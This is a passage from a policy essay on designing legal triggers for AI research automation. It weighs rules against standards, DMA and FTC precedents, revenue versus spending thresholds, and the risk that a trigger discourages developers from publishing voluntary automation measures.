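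A waiting period can rise gradually with the level of automation, for example by three days per percentage point up to 60 days, and so can a required share of spending. An outside test can't, because it either happens or doesn't. Lawmakers could require the test of every large developer whatever its level of automation, so that no one could escape it by reporting a lower figure. They could use the gradual scale for the other obligations, but they would need to trust the measurement at every level above 50 percent, because each disputed point would be worth $10 million.

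### What these rules cost

In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance (such as a speed limit), with standards, whose content a court or regulator settles after the conduct (such as a duty to drive carefully). Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply and to get legal advice about. So a rule is better for conduct that happens often in much the same form, and a standard is better for conduct that is rare and varied. If a detailed rule costs $5 million more to write and saves $500,000 of legal work per case, it pays for itself after ten cases.

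On this reasoning, a research automation trigger needs both precise rules and a general standard. Developers would count agents' work every week, so a rule should set the counting method. Few developers would transfer their research to a foreign partner, and each arrangement would be different, so a standard based on the substance of the arrangement would suit those cases better. A standard would also make avoidance harder to plan, because developers know exactly where to stop under a precise rule.

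Vague rules deter avoidance, but they also worry honest companies. In 2003, FTC staff advised that special dividends, which are one-off payments to a company's owners, could never count as a device for avoiding a merger filing. The FTC later withdrew that advice and said it would have to look at the substance of each case. A company that had planned a deal around the old advice could no longer rely on it. Similarly, an AI developer might hesitate to sign an ordinary cloud contract if a regulator could later call it an avoidance device. Advance rulings, in which the developer describes the arrangement and the regulator decides within a fixed time, would help, but they require staff.

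Critics of the DMA also worry about the Commission's discretion. The International Center for Law & Economics complains that a company has to "manifestly call into question" the presumption to escape designation, while the Commission can designate a company below the thresholds on a looser standard, perhaps using the same evidence. The main example is iPadOS, the software that runs Apple's tablets. It had eleven times the threshold number of business users, according to VnExpress' *Apple's iPadOS subject to tough EU tech rules, EU says*, and the Commission designated it even though it did not meet all the thresholds. That outcome seems sensible, because a rule that could not cover iPadOS would have rewarded Apple for missing a single threshold. But a company in that position can't work out in advance whether the law covers it.

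Apple also had almost fourteen months from the start of the iPadOS investigation before it had to comply. The Commission began investigating in September 2023 and designated iPadOS in April 2024, and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that Apple then had six months to comply. In that time, a laboratory whose automation rose by 20 percentage points a year would go from 50 to 73 percent. An AI regulator could shorten the process by imposing the obligations during the investigation, but this might burden a developer that turned out to be below the threshold.

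Regulators need the power to update definitions, though this creates problems of its own. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, doubt that regulators could keep up. They note that in 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring approval for models with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Two years later, most commercial models were larger than that. Weil and colleagues reply that a law without updates will almost certainly stop covering what lawmakers meant it to cover. They recognise that companies need to plan, that agencies may extend their reach, and that state agencies may lack expertise. They suggest reviews at fixed intervals, a well-resourced body to carry them out, and a clause stating the law's purpose, which would limit later changes. As another safeguard, the DMA lets the Commission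 adjust the method for counting users but not the thresholds themselves.

Appenzeller and Perault, who work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, mainly object to the burden on small companies. They estimate that up to 90 percent of a model's development cost comes before the final training run, so a rule that counted all development costs would cover many start-ups. Their example is a small DeepSeek model whose last training step probably cost less than $1,000, while all the related research at DeepSeek and Meta cost close to $1 billion. Part of this objection doesn't apply to any proposed rule, since Casper and colleagues would leave out open models that a start-up got for free. But start-ups do spend heavily on their own failed experiments, and keeping records of every agent's work would cost a company of 30 people far more, relative to its size, than it would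 cost OpenAI.

Appenzeller and Perault would base thresholds on revenue. That would protect start-ups, but it would also exempt a laboratory with few customers and thousands of research agents. Research spending is probably a better filter for a research automation trigger, with a threshold such as the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan used as an illustration. Five to ten companies in the United States would then have to measure, and a start-up that had not heard of the law could never be presumed to have crossed the trigger.

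The hardest drawback to avoid is the loss of voluntary disclosure. When Anthropic published an automation index and OpenAI published how often people had to step in to help its agents, neither figure could trigger legal obligations. Under a trigger, lawyers at both companies would have good reason to advise against releasing anything that a regulator could use as evidence. The duty to measure would replace some of this disclosure, but only for the quantities named in the law, and developers would lose interest in publishing experimental measures that might be better than the official one. The law could let a regulator use a voluntary figure to open an inspection but not as proof that the developer had crossed the trigger. That would reassure developers only a little, since an inspection is also a burden.

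Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring developers to measure research automation a year or two before any threshold takes effect. Developers would report in confidence, using a common method, while a high figure still had no consequences for them. The regulator would learn how much job logs, payrolls and reported shares normally differ, which it would need to know before accusing anyone of misreporting. Developers that expected the threshold might already understate their figures, so reporting should begin before lawmakers announce where the threshold will be.
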